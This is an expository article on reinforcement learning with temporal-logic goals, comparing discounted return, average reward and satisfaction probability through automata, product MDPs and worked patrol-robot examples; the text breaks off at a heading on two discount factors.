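# Discounting, average reward and satisfaction probability as criteria for "always" and "infinitely often" goals

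## Temporal goals in unending tasks and three ways to score a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trial and error, from numerical rewards. Its best-known successes are in games, which end and start over, but many other jobs have no natural end, such as guarding a building, running a chemical plant or keeping a service online. The goal of such a job is often a condition on how events unfold over time, for example that the temperature always stays under a limit or that the guard passes the vault again and again. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for the verification of computer systems, expresses such conditions precisely. A condition of this sort is called a specification, and each infinite run of the system either satisfies or violates it.

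A learning algorithm needs a number to maximise, and a specification alone does not determine which one. Three common choices are the discounted return, which adds up rewards and gives later ones less weight; the average reward, which is the long-run reward per step; and the satisfaction probability, which is the chance that the agent's run meets the specification. These can rank the same policies differently, so the choice affects what the agent learns to do.

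### A robot that never finishes

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, distinguish episodic tasks, such as running a maze, from continuing tasks, in which the agent learns over a single unbroken lifetime. A patrol robot has a continuing task. Suppose that its building has only two places, a dock and a vault, with a heavy door between them, and that the robot starts at the dock. At every step it chooses one of two actions. *Stay* leaves it where it is. *Go* takes it to the other place with probability 0.9; with probability 0.1 the door sticks and the robot remains where it was. (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use a richer office grid with coffee, mail and four marked locations, but two places are enough for most of the definitions.)

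Such an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state and a transition function P(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A labelling function records which basic facts hold at each step. For the robot, the label *vault* marks every step that ends at the vault, and *dock* marks every step that ends at the dock. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) states the usual assumption that the learner knows the states and actions but not P, and can only sample transitions from a simulator or the real system.

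A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions. A policy maps each finite history to a probability distribution over the next action. Together, the policy and P determine the probability of any event that concerns the run.

Policies differ in how much of the history they use. A memoryless policy looks only at the present state, while a finite-memory policy also keeps a record that can take finitely many values. Suppose the robot stands in a hall between an east room and a west room and must keep visiting both for ever. A deterministic memoryless policy always turns the same way in the hall, so it cannot keep visiting both. A policy that also remembers one bit, the room it visited last, can alternate between them. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) note in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that optimal policies for LTL objectives depend on the history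 in general. Some policies need unbounded memory, such as one that waits at the dock for 1 step before its first trip to the vault, then for 2 steps, then 4, doubling the wait each time.

### Always, eventually, infinitely often

LTL builds formulas from basic facts, the connectives "not", "and" and "or", and operators for time. X a means that a holds at the next step. The formula a U b means that a holds until b does, and that b does hold at some point. Four patterns matter most for unending tasks:

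- G a, "always a". A robot that never leaves the dock satisfies G dock.
- F a, "eventually a". F vault requires one visit to the vault, however late.
- GF a, "infinitely often a". After every moment, another a still lies ahead. GF vault requires the robot to keep coming back, however long the gaps, so the robot with the doubling waits satisfies it.
- FG a, "eventually always a". FG dock permits any amount of wandering, provided that the robot at last parks at the dock for good.

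Yang and colleagues write three standard control problems this way. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, getting a car to its destination is F goal, and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is FG up.

Each of the patterns is either a safety or a liveness specification. A safety specification rules out something bad, and any run that violates it does so within finitely many steps, after which no continuation can satisfy it. For example, one step into the vault violates G dock. A liveness specification requires something good, and any finite beginning can be extended to a satisfying run by some sequence of later labels, although the environment may not allow that sequence. F vault, GF vault and FG dock are all liveness specifications.

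An observer who has seen only a finite part of a run may be able to tell that G dock has failed or that F vault has succeeded, but never that G dock has succeeded or that F vault has failed. With GF vault the observer can tell neither, because any finite part of the run leaves both outcomes open. Kazemi and colleagues work with a narrower class, absolute liveness, in which a satisfying run still satisfies the specification after any finite prefix is added.

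### From a formula to an automaton

No algorithm can inspect a whole infinite run, but a finite automaton can follow one step by step, reading each step's label and moving between finitely many states. An acceptance condition then separates satisfying runs from violating ones based only on what happens infinitely often. Specifications that such automata can capture are called ω-regular, and they include every LTL formula.

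A Büchi automaton has a set of accepting transitions, and it accepts a run if at least one of them occurs infinitely often. GF vault needs only one state q with two loops, an accepting one for steps labelled *vault* and a non-accepting one for all other steps. G dock needs two states, *intact* and *broken*. The automaton starts in *intact*, where each step that ends at the dock is an accepting loop. A step that ends anywhere else leads to *broken*, which has no exit and no accepting transition. The patrol of the east and west rooms, GF east ∧ GF west, also needs two states. They record which of the two rooms must be visited next, which is the bit that the robot had to remember in the hall. Only the transition that completes a round is accepting.

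A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs (A, R) of sets of states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits some state of A infinitely often and every state of R only finitely often. An automaton for FG dock can use two states, *in* if the latest step ended at the dock and *out* if it did not, with the single pair A = {in}, R = {out}. Deterministic Rabin automata capture every ω-regular specification, including FG dock, which no deterministic Büchi automaton can capture.

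A Büchi automaton can make up for this with nondeterministic guesses, but in a random environment the policy has to make those guesses from the past alone. If the automaton must guess the next toss of a coin, almost every run that should count as satisfying is rejected. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) calls an automaton good for MDPs if its guesses never lower the best achievable satisfaction probability. Limit-deterministic automata, which make no guesses after the first accepting transition, have this property under mild conditions.

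### The product and its end components

The product runs the environment and the automaton side by side, so each of its states pairs the robot's location with what the automaton has recorded. Its probabilities come from the environment, and a step is accepting when the automaton takes an accepting transition.

For GF vault and the two-place building, the product has the states (dock, q) and (vault, q). It has six possible transitions:

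| From | Action | To | Probability | Accepting step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (dock, q) | stay | (dock, q) | 1 | no |
| (dock, q) | go | (vault, q) | 0.9 | yes |
| (dock, q) | go | (dock, q) | 0.1 | no |
| (vault, q) | stay | (vault, q) | 1 | yes |
| (vault, q) | go | (dock, q) | 0.9 | no |
| (vault, q) | go | (vault, q) | 0.1 | yes |

Because the automaton has one state, this product has the same structure as the building. The product for G dock has a different structure, with reachable states (dock, intact), (vault, broken) and (dock, broken). A robot that returns to the dock after a forbidden trip is in the same room as before but in a different product state.

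An end component is a set of states and actions within which a policy can stay for ever and get from any state to any other. Formally, each chosen action must lead back into the set with probability 1, and the graph of the chosen actions must be strongly connected (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation*). The product for GF vault has six end components. Two of them are staying at the dock and staying at the vault. The other four contain both places and include *go* at each, with *stay* included at neither, only at the dock, only at the vault, or at both. An end component is accepting if it contains an accepting step, and all six do except staying at the dock.

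With probability 1, every run ends up in some end component. Because the product is finite, some pairs of state and action recur forever. If such a pair produces a given successor with probability p, the chance that this successor fails to appear in n further tries is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. With the sticking door, p is 0.1, and the chance of 100 attempts in a row without a jam is about 1 in 38,000. So every possible successor of a recurring pair recurs too, which means that recurring pairs lead only to recurring states. The run also keeps returning to each recurring state from every other, so these states are all reachable from one another. The recurring pairs thus form an end component, and with probability 1 the run satisfies the specification exactly when that component is accepting.

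This turns a question about infinite runs into one about reaching a set of states and staying there. The satisfaction probability of a policy is the probability that its run settles in an accepting end component. A run can enter an accepting component and still fail, because the component may contain a smaller one that is not accepting. For example, a robot that can move between both places may stay at the dock forever. But if the policy keeps choosing at random among the component's actions once inside, it almost surely takes every step in the component infinitely often. The best achievable satisfaction probability is therefore the highest probability of reaching an accepting component. Kazemi and colleagues note that optimal policies can be memoryless on the product, which makes them finite-memory policies in the environment.

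The door always opens eventually, so the best probability for GF vault is 1. If an icy ramp replaces the door, *go* takes the robot across with probability 0.95 and drops it into an inescapable pit with probability 0.05. The dock and vault no longer form an end component, because every crossing can end in the pit. Only three end components remain: staying at the dock, staying at the vault, and lying in the pit. The best policy crosses once and stays at the vault, which satisfies GF vault with probability 0.95. A robot that keeps shuttling back and forth is more likely than not to be in the pit after 14 crossings, and it satisfies GF vault with probability 0.

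### The three formulas

Let r(t) be the reward at step t, let φ be the specification, and let E and Pr stand for expectation and probability over the runs that a policy produces. The policy's three scores are

Discounted return = E[ r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + … ], with γ between 0 and 1

Average reward = lim inf, as T → ∞, of (1/T) · E[ r(0) + r(1) + … + r(T − 1) ]

Satisfaction probability = Pr[ the run satisfies φ ]

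The discounted return weights a reward t steps away by γ^t. At γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half a per cent of an immediate one, and at γ = 0.99 for about 60 per cent. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ close enough to 1.

The average reward, also known as mean payoff or limit average, is defined here as the limit inferior of the running mean reward, which is roughly the lowest level to which the mean keeps returning. The limit inferior is used because the running mean may not converge. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step that ends at the vault, and spends alternate blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps at the dock and at the vault. Its mean reward then keeps oscillating between about one third and two thirds, and the limit inferior is one third. However, in a finite environment with bounded rewards, some memoryless policy is optimal and its running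 mean converges.

The reward is still 1 for each step that ends at the vault, and the example again includes the sticking door. The formulas give the following scores for four policies that start at the dock.

| Policy | Discounted return (γ = 0.9) | Average reward | Probability of GF vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the dock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the vault and stay there | 9.89 | 1 | 1 |
| Choose *go* at every step | 5.23 | 0.5 | 1 |
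| Visit after waits of 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps | 2.06 | 0 | 1 |

The robot with the doubling waits never stops visiting the vault, so it has the same satisfaction probability as the robot that stays there. But its visits become so rare that their share of all steps falls to zero, so its average reward is the same as that of the robot that never leaves the dock.

### Rewards with a memory

An ordinary reward function scores a single transition regardless of what came before it, which is not enough for a robot that should be rewarded only when it has completed a round of both rooms. A reward machine, developed by Toro Icarte and colleagues, is a finite automaton that follows the run and gives rewards that depend on its own state. It has a finite set of states U, a starting state, an update rule and a reward rule. In their example of delivering coffee to an office, the machine gives no reward in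 its "no coffee yet" state. When the agent picks up the coffee, the machine moves to another state, in which it rewards delivery. A machine with no terminal states can describe a task that never ends.

Once the state includes the reward machine's state, rewards that depended on history depend only on the present. The agent can therefore run any standard algorithm on pairs (s, u) of environment state and machine state. This is the product construction again, with rewards in place of accepting steps. Definitions differ in what the machine takes as input. The "abstract" reward machines of Alur and colleagues take only the labels, so one machine must work for every environment with the same labels. The machines of Le and colleagues take the full transition of state, action and next state, so their design can depend on the states and actions of a particular environment.

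### Environments in which mistakes are final

In a communicating environment, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second with positive probability. The building with the sticking door is communicating. A weakly communicating environment may also have states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does, such as a loading bay where the robot is delivered and from which every action pushes it inside. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) traces the two notions to Bather (1973) and Platzman (1977). Apart from such passing states, "mistakes can always be undone" in both classes, as Yu and Heidt (2026) put it in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*. The best achievable average reward is therefore the same from every starting state.

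A multichain environment is one in which, under some policy, the agent can end up in different sets of states that it never leaves. The building with the icy ramp is multichain, and its best average reward depends on the starting state. With a reward of 1 for each step that ends at the vault, the best average is 1 from the vault, 0.95 from the dock and 0 from the pit. Yu and Heidt argue that almost any real system with irrevocable decisions has this structure, and give the example of a machine that descends a slope too steep to climb again.

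Even the building with the sticking door is multichain, because the policy *stay* everywhere ends at the dock or at the vault depending on where it began. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) uses "multichain" more broadly, for every MDP, as a synonym of "general". Whether a mistake can be final depends on whether the environment is at least weakly communicating. The same condition matters for the product, because the agent learns there. The building with the door is communicating, but its product for G dock is not, because no policy leads from (dock, broken) back to (dock, intact).

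### What it means to express a goal

A designer who wants GF vault but gives the agent a reward has replaced one objective with another. Alur and colleagues define when this replacement is sound. An optimality-preserving translation is a computable procedure that takes the states, actions, starting state, labels and specification, but not the transition probabilities, and returns a new objective, such as a reward machine with a discount factor. For every choice of transition probabilities, each policy that is optimal for the new objective must also maximise the probability of satisfying the original specification.

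The definition does not require every policy that maximises satisfaction probability to be optimal for the reward. For example, staying at the vault and shuttling both satisfy GF vault with certainty, so a reward may favour staying. The definition also does not cover policies that are only close to optimal, which are usually all that a learner finds. Alur and colleagues handle these with a separate property, robustness, which requires policies that are nearly optimal for the new objective to be nearly optimal for the specification.

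Discounted return or average reward expresses a goal if someone can fix the rewards (and the discount factor, for discounted return) before knowing the probabilities, and the optimal policies maximise satisfaction probability in every environment. A reward does not express GF vault if its optimal policy sends the robot to the vault when the door opens on nine attempts in ten, but keeps it at the dock when the door opens on one attempt in a million.

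## One discount factor at every step

The most direct way to turn GF vault into a reward is the per-visit reward, which gives a reward of 1 at every accepting step of the product and 0 at every other step, and discounts all steps by the same γ. For an "always" goal, the counterpart is a penalty at the step that violates the specification. Both schemes work with standard learning algorithms, and the designer can set them up without knowing the transition probabilities. Whether the optimal policies also maximise satisfaction probability depends on γ, and a value that suffices in one environment can fail in another.

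### Speed bought with probability

Suppose the robot has two ways from the dock to the vault. An icy ramp takes one step and brings the robot to the vault with probability 0.6 and into an inescapable pit with probability 0.4. A corridor always leads to the vault but takes 11 steps. Once at the vault, the robot stays there and earns 1 per step. It satisfies GF vault with probability 0.6 if it takes the ramp and with probability 1 if it takes the corridor.

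The reward of the nth step has weight γ^(n−1), so

Return by the ramp = 0.6 · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 0.6 / (1 − γ)

Return by the corridor = γ^10 + γ^11 + … = γ^10 / (1 − γ)

The factor 1/(1 − γ) cancels, so the ramp has the higher value whenever γ^10 < 0.6, or γ is below about 0.950. The ramp's value is 6.0 and the corridor's is 3.5 at γ = 0.9, compared with 60 and 90.4 at γ = 0.99.

If a ramp succeeds with probability p and a corridor takes n steps, the corridor has the higher discounted value when γ^(n−1) > p, or equivalently when γ is above the threshold p^(1/(n−1)).

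| Success probability of the ramp | Corridor of 11 steps | Corridor of 101 steps | Corridor of 1,001 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.950 | 0.9949 | 0.99949 |
| 0.9 | 0.990 | 0.9989 | 0.99989 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.99999 |

The threshold tends to 1 as the corridor gets longer, because the exponent 1/(n − 1) tends to 0, and it also tends to 1 as p does. When p is close to 1, the threshold is roughly 1 − (1 − p)/(n − 1), so 1/(1 − γ), often called the effective horizon, must exceed the extra delay divided by the risk. A robot that should accept 100 extra steps to avoid a 1 per cent risk needs an effective horizon of about 10,000 steps. No γ below 1 exceeds all of these thresholds, so no fixed γ works in every environment. Increasing the reward per visit does not help, because it multiplies both returns by the same number.

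*DeepLTL* (2024) gives an example in which the standard discounted return is higher for a risky action than for a safe one. The safe action always leads to a cycle that contains an accepting state. The risky action leads to such a cycle with probability 0.99 and to a dead end with probability 0.01.

### A neglected obligation

Discounting can also produce a policy that never satisfies the specification, even though satisfying it involves no risk. Suppose the robot must inspect a distant boiler infinitely often, and its ordinary work gives a reward of 1 per step. An inspection trip takes 50 steps, during which the robot receives no reward, and gives a reward of 100 on return. The robot satisfies the specification with probability 1 if it keeps making trips and with probability 0 if it only works.

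At departure, the trip is worth 100 · γ^50, and the 50 steps of wages given up for it are worth (1 − γ^50)/(1 − γ).

| γ | Value of the payment | Wages lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7.7 | 18.5 |
| 0.99 | 60.5 | 39.5 |

At γ = 0.95, the robot gets a lower discounted return from making the trip than from continuing to work. It faces the same choice at every later step of work, so it never goes. The break-even value of γ is about 0.976.

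Above the break-even point, the robot makes one inspection trip after another, because it faces the same choice each time it returns to work. At γ = 0.99, endless trips are worth 153 and endless work is worth 100. The specification now holds with certainty, but the robot does no work. To get both work and inspections, the designer would need a reward that depends on the time since the last inspection, which a reward machine could provide.

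The designer could instead keep γ at 0.95 and raise the payment. For a trip of k steps, the payment must exceed (γ^(−k) − 1)/(1 − γ), which grows exponentially with k. At γ = 0.95 this is about 240 for 50 steps and about 3,360 for 100 steps. If doors on the way can stick, the length of the trip depends on probabilities that the designer does not know. Without wages, the robot would make the trip at any γ above 0, because some reward is better than none. The neglect therefore comes from combining a distant reward with a steady one in a single discounted sum.

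### A postponed violation

For "always" goals, discounting penalizes late failures less than early ones. Suppose the temperature of a chemical plant must always stay under a limit, and the cooling line is slowly clogging. The controller can flush the line now, which overheats the plant at step 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise keeps it safe permanently, or it can leave the line alone, and the plant will certainly overheat at step 100. Flushing satisfies the specification with probability 0.9, and waiting with probability 0.

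With a penalty of 1 at the first violation, the expected discounted penalty is 0.1 for flushing and γ^99 for waiting. Waiting has the lower expected penalty whenever γ is below 0.1^(1/99), or about 0.977. At γ = 0.95, the certain violation from waiting has a discounted penalty of only 0.006, about a sixteenth of the expected penalty for flushing. Raising the penalty for a violation doesn't change which action is preferred, because it scales both values equally.

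With a reward of 1 for every step before a violation, waiting earns (1 − γ^99)/(1 − γ) and flushing earns 0.9/(1 − γ). Waiting is therefore better under the same condition as before, γ^99 < 0.1.

### A penalty that needs memory

Raising γ far enough solves all three problems above, but in some cases it makes matters worse. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that must reach a goal without ever entering a bad state, such as bumping into a table. The agent has two actions. *Scrape* passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal, so it never satisfies the specification. *Slip* reaches the goal cleanly with probability 1 − p, and otherwise leaves the agent in a bad state forever. The agent should therefore choose *slip* whenever p is below 1.

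Littman and colleagues set γ = 0.8, with a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty of r for each step in a bad state. The returns are

Return of *scrape* = 0.64 − 0.8r

Return of *slip* = 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr

The 4 in the second line is the discounted sum of the endless penalties. With p = 0.1, *slip* has the higher value if r exceeds 0.16. With p = 0.3, *scrape* has the higher value even without a penalty, and its advantage grows as r increases, so no penalty makes *slip* the better choice.

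For a general γ, the same calculation gives a suitable penalty only if the slip probability p is less than 1 − γ. At γ = 0.95, p must be under 0.05. A higher γ makes the problem worse here because it gives more weight to the repeated penalties after a slip, even though the first bad state already violates the specification.

The product with the automaton fixes this by adding memory. If the agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal only when its record is clean, *scrape* earns 0 and *slip* earns 0.64(1 − p), which is the right order for every p below 1. Littman and colleagues likewise add a record of whether the agent has already met a bad state. Memory doesn't fix the example with the ramp and the corridor, where the reward already depends on the product state and the ramp still scores higher when γ is too low.

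### More memory does not remove the need for a threshold

Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine can solve this problem in general. For the goal F b ("eventually b"), there is an environment with fixed states, actions and labels in which every combination of a reward machine and a discount factor fails for some choice of transition probabilities. Therefore, no translation from LTL to discounted reward machines can always preserve optimality if the environment stays unchanged.

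The proof needs only four states: a start, a goal where b holds, a waiting room and a pit. At the start the agent can *leap*, which takes it to the goal with probability p and into the pit otherwise. Or it can *wait*, which takes it to the waiting room, where at each step a door to the goal opens with probability q. It never leaves the goal or the pit. Suppose that someone has already chosen a reward machine, with rewards between 0 and 1, and a discount factor. The argument then has four steps:

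1. Set p = 1 and q = 0. Leaping now always reaches the goal and waiting never does. To rank them correctly, the reward machine must give the leap a higher return than the endless wait. Call the difference ε.
2. Find a number of steps t so large that γ^t/(1 − γ) is at most ε/2. Whatever happens after t steps can then change the return by at most ε/2.
3. Raise q slightly above 0, but keep it so small that the door almost certainly stays shut for the first t steps. Waiting now reaches the goal with probability 1. Its return is still clearly below that of the leap, because the success almost always comes too late to count for much.
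4. Lower p slightly below 1. The return of the leap hardly changes, so leaping still has the higher return. But it satisfies F b only with probability p, while waiting satisfies it with certainty.

For example, suppose that, with the per-visit reward, γ = 0.99, the leap succeeds half the time, and the door opens on one attempt in a thousand. Leaping is then worth 50 and waiting about 9. Waiting is worth more only if γ exceeds about 0.999, or about 0.999999 if the door opens on one attempt in a million.

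The proof does not rely on the reward machine having finitely many states, so, as Alur and colleagues point out, the result holds for any discounted reward, including one that depends on the entire history. They add that a small modification covers safety specifications. The plant with the clogged cooling line illustrates the idea, since waiting there leads to a certain but late violation, while flushing gives some chance of avoiding one. The proof also covers GF b and FG b. The agent never leaves the goal once it is there, so every run in this environment satisfies either all three of F b, GF b and FG b or none of them.

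The theorem does not affect specifications whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps. For example, if the robot must visit the vault within its first three steps, a reward machine can give a reward of 1 at the third step if the robot has done so. The return is then γ² times the satisfaction probability, so the same policies maximize both at every γ.

### Theorems with a sufficiently large discount factor

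Several papers nevertheless prove that a discounted reward yields a satisfying policy if γ is close enough to 1. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem of Alur and colleagues, in which the discount factor is fixed before the transition probabilities are chosen. The positive results show that a sufficient γ exists for each environment once its transition probabilities are fixed.

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) propose an early scheme of this kind in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*. They translate the specification into a deterministic Rabin automaton and define a separate reward function for each of its acceptance pairs. States that must recur get a positive reward, states that may occur only finitely often get a penalty, and all other states get zero. Their theorem is that if some policy satisfies the specification with probability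 1, then for some pair, every policy that maximises discounted return also satisfies it with probability 1, provided that γ and the penalty are large enough. They conjecture that, with suitable rewards, maximising discounted return also maximises the satisfaction probability when no policy can achieve probability 1.

In one experiment, an agent on a five-by-five grid had to visit two regions infinitely often and always avoid a third. The product had 150 states, the reward and the penalty were both 500, and γ was 0.98. After 600 trials of 200 steps each, the agent had learned a satisfying policy. The other experiment involved two traffic lights, and its product had 11,840 states. Learning improved the controller until it often met its specification in simulation, although a controller that always meets it may not exist.

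However, the theorem does not hold in general. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the scheme may fail to find optimal strategies and may underestimate the satisfaction probability. The proof has a gap involving traps. It assumes, for contradiction, that an optimal policy can get stuck in a set of states without reward, and relies on the satisfying policy earning more from those same states. But if the agent is in a trap, no policy earns anything, so there is no contradiction.

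The penalty can also be too large. Suppose the robot must visit the vault infinitely often and use a freight lift only finitely often, and it can reach the vault from the dock only by riding the lift once. If each step at the vault earns a reward of 1 and each ride incurs a penalty of w, then riding once and staying at the vault has value γ/(1 − γ) − w, while staying at the dock has value 0. At γ = 0.98, any penalty above 49 keeps the robot at the dock forever, so it is certain to violate a specification it could have satisfied with certainty. The theorem allows any penalty above some minimum, but in this example the penalty must also stay below a maximum that depends on γ.

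Later work replaced Rabin automata with Büchi automata, which need no penalties. In *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020) use a generalised Büchi automaton, which has several sets of accepting transitions and requires a run to take transitions from each set infinitely often. They add a record of the sets visited in the current round and give a fixed reward for each new one. According to their theorem, if a satisfying policy that is memoryless on the product exists, then maximising discounted return yields a satisfying policy for any γ above some threshold γ*.

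Oura and colleagues call a policy "satisfying" if it meets the specification with probability greater than 0. Both the ramp and the corridor would qualify, and so would a ramp that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. The theorem rules out policies that are certain to fail, but not a policy that nearly always fails when a perfect one exists. Oura and colleagues leave maximising the satisfaction probability to future work.

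Their theorem would be false if "satisfying" meant "with probability 1". Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) show in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* that, under a per-visit reward, a risky policy with more frequent accepting steps can earn a higher return than a safer one even as γ tends to 1. In that case there is no discount threshold. The ramp and the corridor have a threshold only because both lead to the same long-run reward of 1 per step.

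The proof by Oura and colleagues also shows what information is needed to calculate γ*. A policy that is certain to fail can collect rewards only for a limited time, so its return stays below some bound however close γ is to 1. If a policy has some chance of success, its return grows without limit as γ tends to 1. The γ at which this return exceeds the bound depends on how much a failing policy can collect, how likely the other policy is to reach an accepting end component, how long it takes to get there, and how often rewards recur there. All four depend on the transition probabilities. Suppose that one policy quickly collects five rewards of 1 and then gets stuck, while another succeeds immediately with probability 0.01 and then earns 1 per step. The second has the higher return only if 0.01/(1 − γ) exceeds about 5, which requires γ above about 0.998.

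In their experiment, a robot moved between eight rooms that all opened onto one corridor, and each move went as intended with probability 0.9. The robot had to enter two of the rooms infinitely often and always avoid four others. With γ = 0.95, it learned a policy that satisfied the specification, and it learned faster than with an ordinary Büchi automaton, which prescribes the order of the two rooms. An earlier method that did not record the visited rooms failed, as the memoryless policy did in the hall between the east and west rooms. The experiment supports recording the visited rooms, but it gives little guidance on choosing γ, because nobody knows in advance whether 0.95 is high enough for another building.

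More recent guarantees can be stronger about probability but still not specify γ. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves, under an assumption about the product, only that there exist a discount factor and an upper bound on the rewards for which the policy with the highest discounted return also has the highest satisfaction probability. Alur and colleagues reviewed earlier guarantees of this type, including one for a scheme with two discount factors, and noted that the sufficient value depends on the transition probabilities there too.

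### The case for discounting

Despite these problems, discounting has practical advantages. One is that it makes values easy to compute. Many algorithms repeatedly update an estimate V(s) of the best return from each state s, using the rule

V(s) ← the maximum over actions a of E[ r + γ · V(s′) ]

where r is the next reward and s′ the next state. If two estimates differ by at most d in every state, then after one update they differ by at most γd. An update with this property is called a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, which is the true optimal return, and repeated updates approach it from any starting estimate.

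Convergence slows as γ approaches 1, so a designer who raises γ to protect the specification needs more computation. At γ = 0.95, about 45 updates of all states reduce the largest possible error by a factor of ten. At γ = 0.999, this takes about 2,300 updates. It takes about 23,000 at γ = 0.9999, the value a robot needs if it is to accept 100 extra steps to avoid a 1 per cent risk.

Discounting also makes it possible to learn from finite experience. With rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first t steps contributes at most γ^t/(1 − γ) to the return. At γ = 0.95, a learner that ignores everything after step 149 misjudges a policy's return by at most 0.01. At γ = 0.999, it has to look about 11,500 steps ahead for the same accuracy. Alur and colleagues use the same bound in their proof to show that a reward machine is insensitive to late successes, which prevents discounted return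 from expressing "eventually".

For the same reason, small errors in the estimated probabilities do little harm. If a robot earns 1 per step for as long as it stays in a room, and its probability of staying is 0.999 instead of 1, its return at γ = 0.95 falls only from 20 to 19.6. The simulation lemma, which Littman and colleagues cite in favour of discounting, generalises this: a policy that is optimal in a sufficiently accurate model of the environment is nearly optimal in the environment itself. Alur and colleagues add that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action from experience, converges for discounted rewards. Other algorithms have a bound on how many times they output a policy that is clearly worse than optimal, and the bound does not depend on the unknown transition probabilities. No algorithm has such a bound for all LTL specifications.

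One compromise is to raise γ gradually instead of fixing it. Le and colleagues show that approximately solving a sequence of discounted problems leads, in the limit, to optimal policies for average reward. But they note that no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for average reward in bounded time.

Finally, early success is sometimes worth more than late success. Suppose the robot has probability 1 − γ of breaking down for good after each step. It is then still running at step n with probability γ^(n−1), so the discounted return equals the expected sum of undiscounted rewards before the breakdown. If the probability of a breakdown is 0.1 per step, the robot has only a 35 per cent chance of getting through the 11-step corridor, so the ramp, with its 60 per cent chance, is the better choice. Similarly, if the chemical plant has a 3 per cent chance of closing after each step, it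 has only about a 5 per cent chance of still running at step 100. Leaving the cooling line alone is then safer than flushing it, because flushing causes overheating 10 per cent of the time.

In such cases the designer should estimate γ from data on breakdowns or closures. A designer who sets γ to 0.95 merely to speed up training gets the policy that would suit a robot with an average lifetime of 20 steps.

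## Separate discounting at accepting steps

A uniform discount penalises long gaps between visits, although GF vault permits them. Several later schemes therefore discount mainly or only at accepting steps. In a finite environment, their scores approach the satisfaction probability as the discount factors approach 1, and a discount threshold always exists. The threshold still depends on the transition probabilities, because a run that takes many accepting steps before it fails can score almost as much as a run that succeeds.

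### A goal behind every accepting step

Hahn and colleagues introduced the earliest of these schemes in the 2018 paper that exposed the flaw in the Rabin rewards. They pick a number ζ (zeta) between 0 and 1 and add a goal state to the product. Each accepting step leads to the goal with probability 1 − ζ, and otherwise the run continues as it would in the original product. The agent maximises the probability of reaching the goal, which it never leaves. A designer can set this up without knowing the transition probabilities, since a simulator only has to toss a biased coin at each accepting step.

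A run that would make n accepting steps misses the goal only if the coin comes up "continue" all n times, which has probability ζ^n, so it scores 1 − ζ^n. A run with endless accepting steps scores 1. The time between accepting steps does not affect the score. In the example with the icy ramp and the corridor, the ramp scores 0.6 and the corridor scores 1 at every ζ, however long the corridor is.

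The scheme uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, and the agent makes the automaton's nondeterministic choices by taking extra actions. The scheme therefore covers every ω-regular specification, including FG dock.

For a policy that is memoryless on the product, let a be its satisfaction probability and f the expected number of accepting steps before the run settles in its final end component. Hahn and colleagues prove that

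a ≤ score ≤ a + (1 − ζ) · f

The first inequality holds because a satisfying run reaches the goal with probability 1. The second holds because a failing run can reach the goal only through the accepting steps it takes before it settles, and each of these adds at most 1 − ζ to the score.

A finite product has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so f has a largest value and there is a gap δ between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. If (1 − ζ) times the largest f is below δ, the policy with the highest score also has the highest satisfaction probability. If some policy satisfies the specification with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 works, because a policy that sometimes settles in a non-accepting component cannot reach the goal with certainty. By contrast, in some environments the per-visit reward with a uniform discount has no threshold that guarantees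 a policy with the highest satisfaction probability.

### Why rare visits still add up to 1

When ζ is close to 1, the agent rarely reaches the goal state, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from. In *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues remove the goal state and obtain the same ranking of policies from a discounted sum. Each accepting step gives the agent a reward and multiplies all later rewards by ζ. Other steps don't change the discount.

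If the reward is 1 − ζ, the sums are

Endless accepting steps: (1 − ζ) · (1 + ζ + ζ² + …) = 1

Only n accepting steps: (1 − ζ) · (1 + ζ + … + ζ^(n−1)) = 1 − ζ^n

These are the probabilities of reaching the goal in the original scheme, because the (n+1)th accepting step happens before the goal only if the coin has already come up "continue" n times. The factor ζ^n in the sum is the probability of n such tosses.

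In the building with the sticking door, the robot whose waits double now scores 1, as does the robot that stays at the vault. The robot that never leaves the dock scores 0. For all four policies in that example, the new score equals the probability of GF vault.

### Two discount factors

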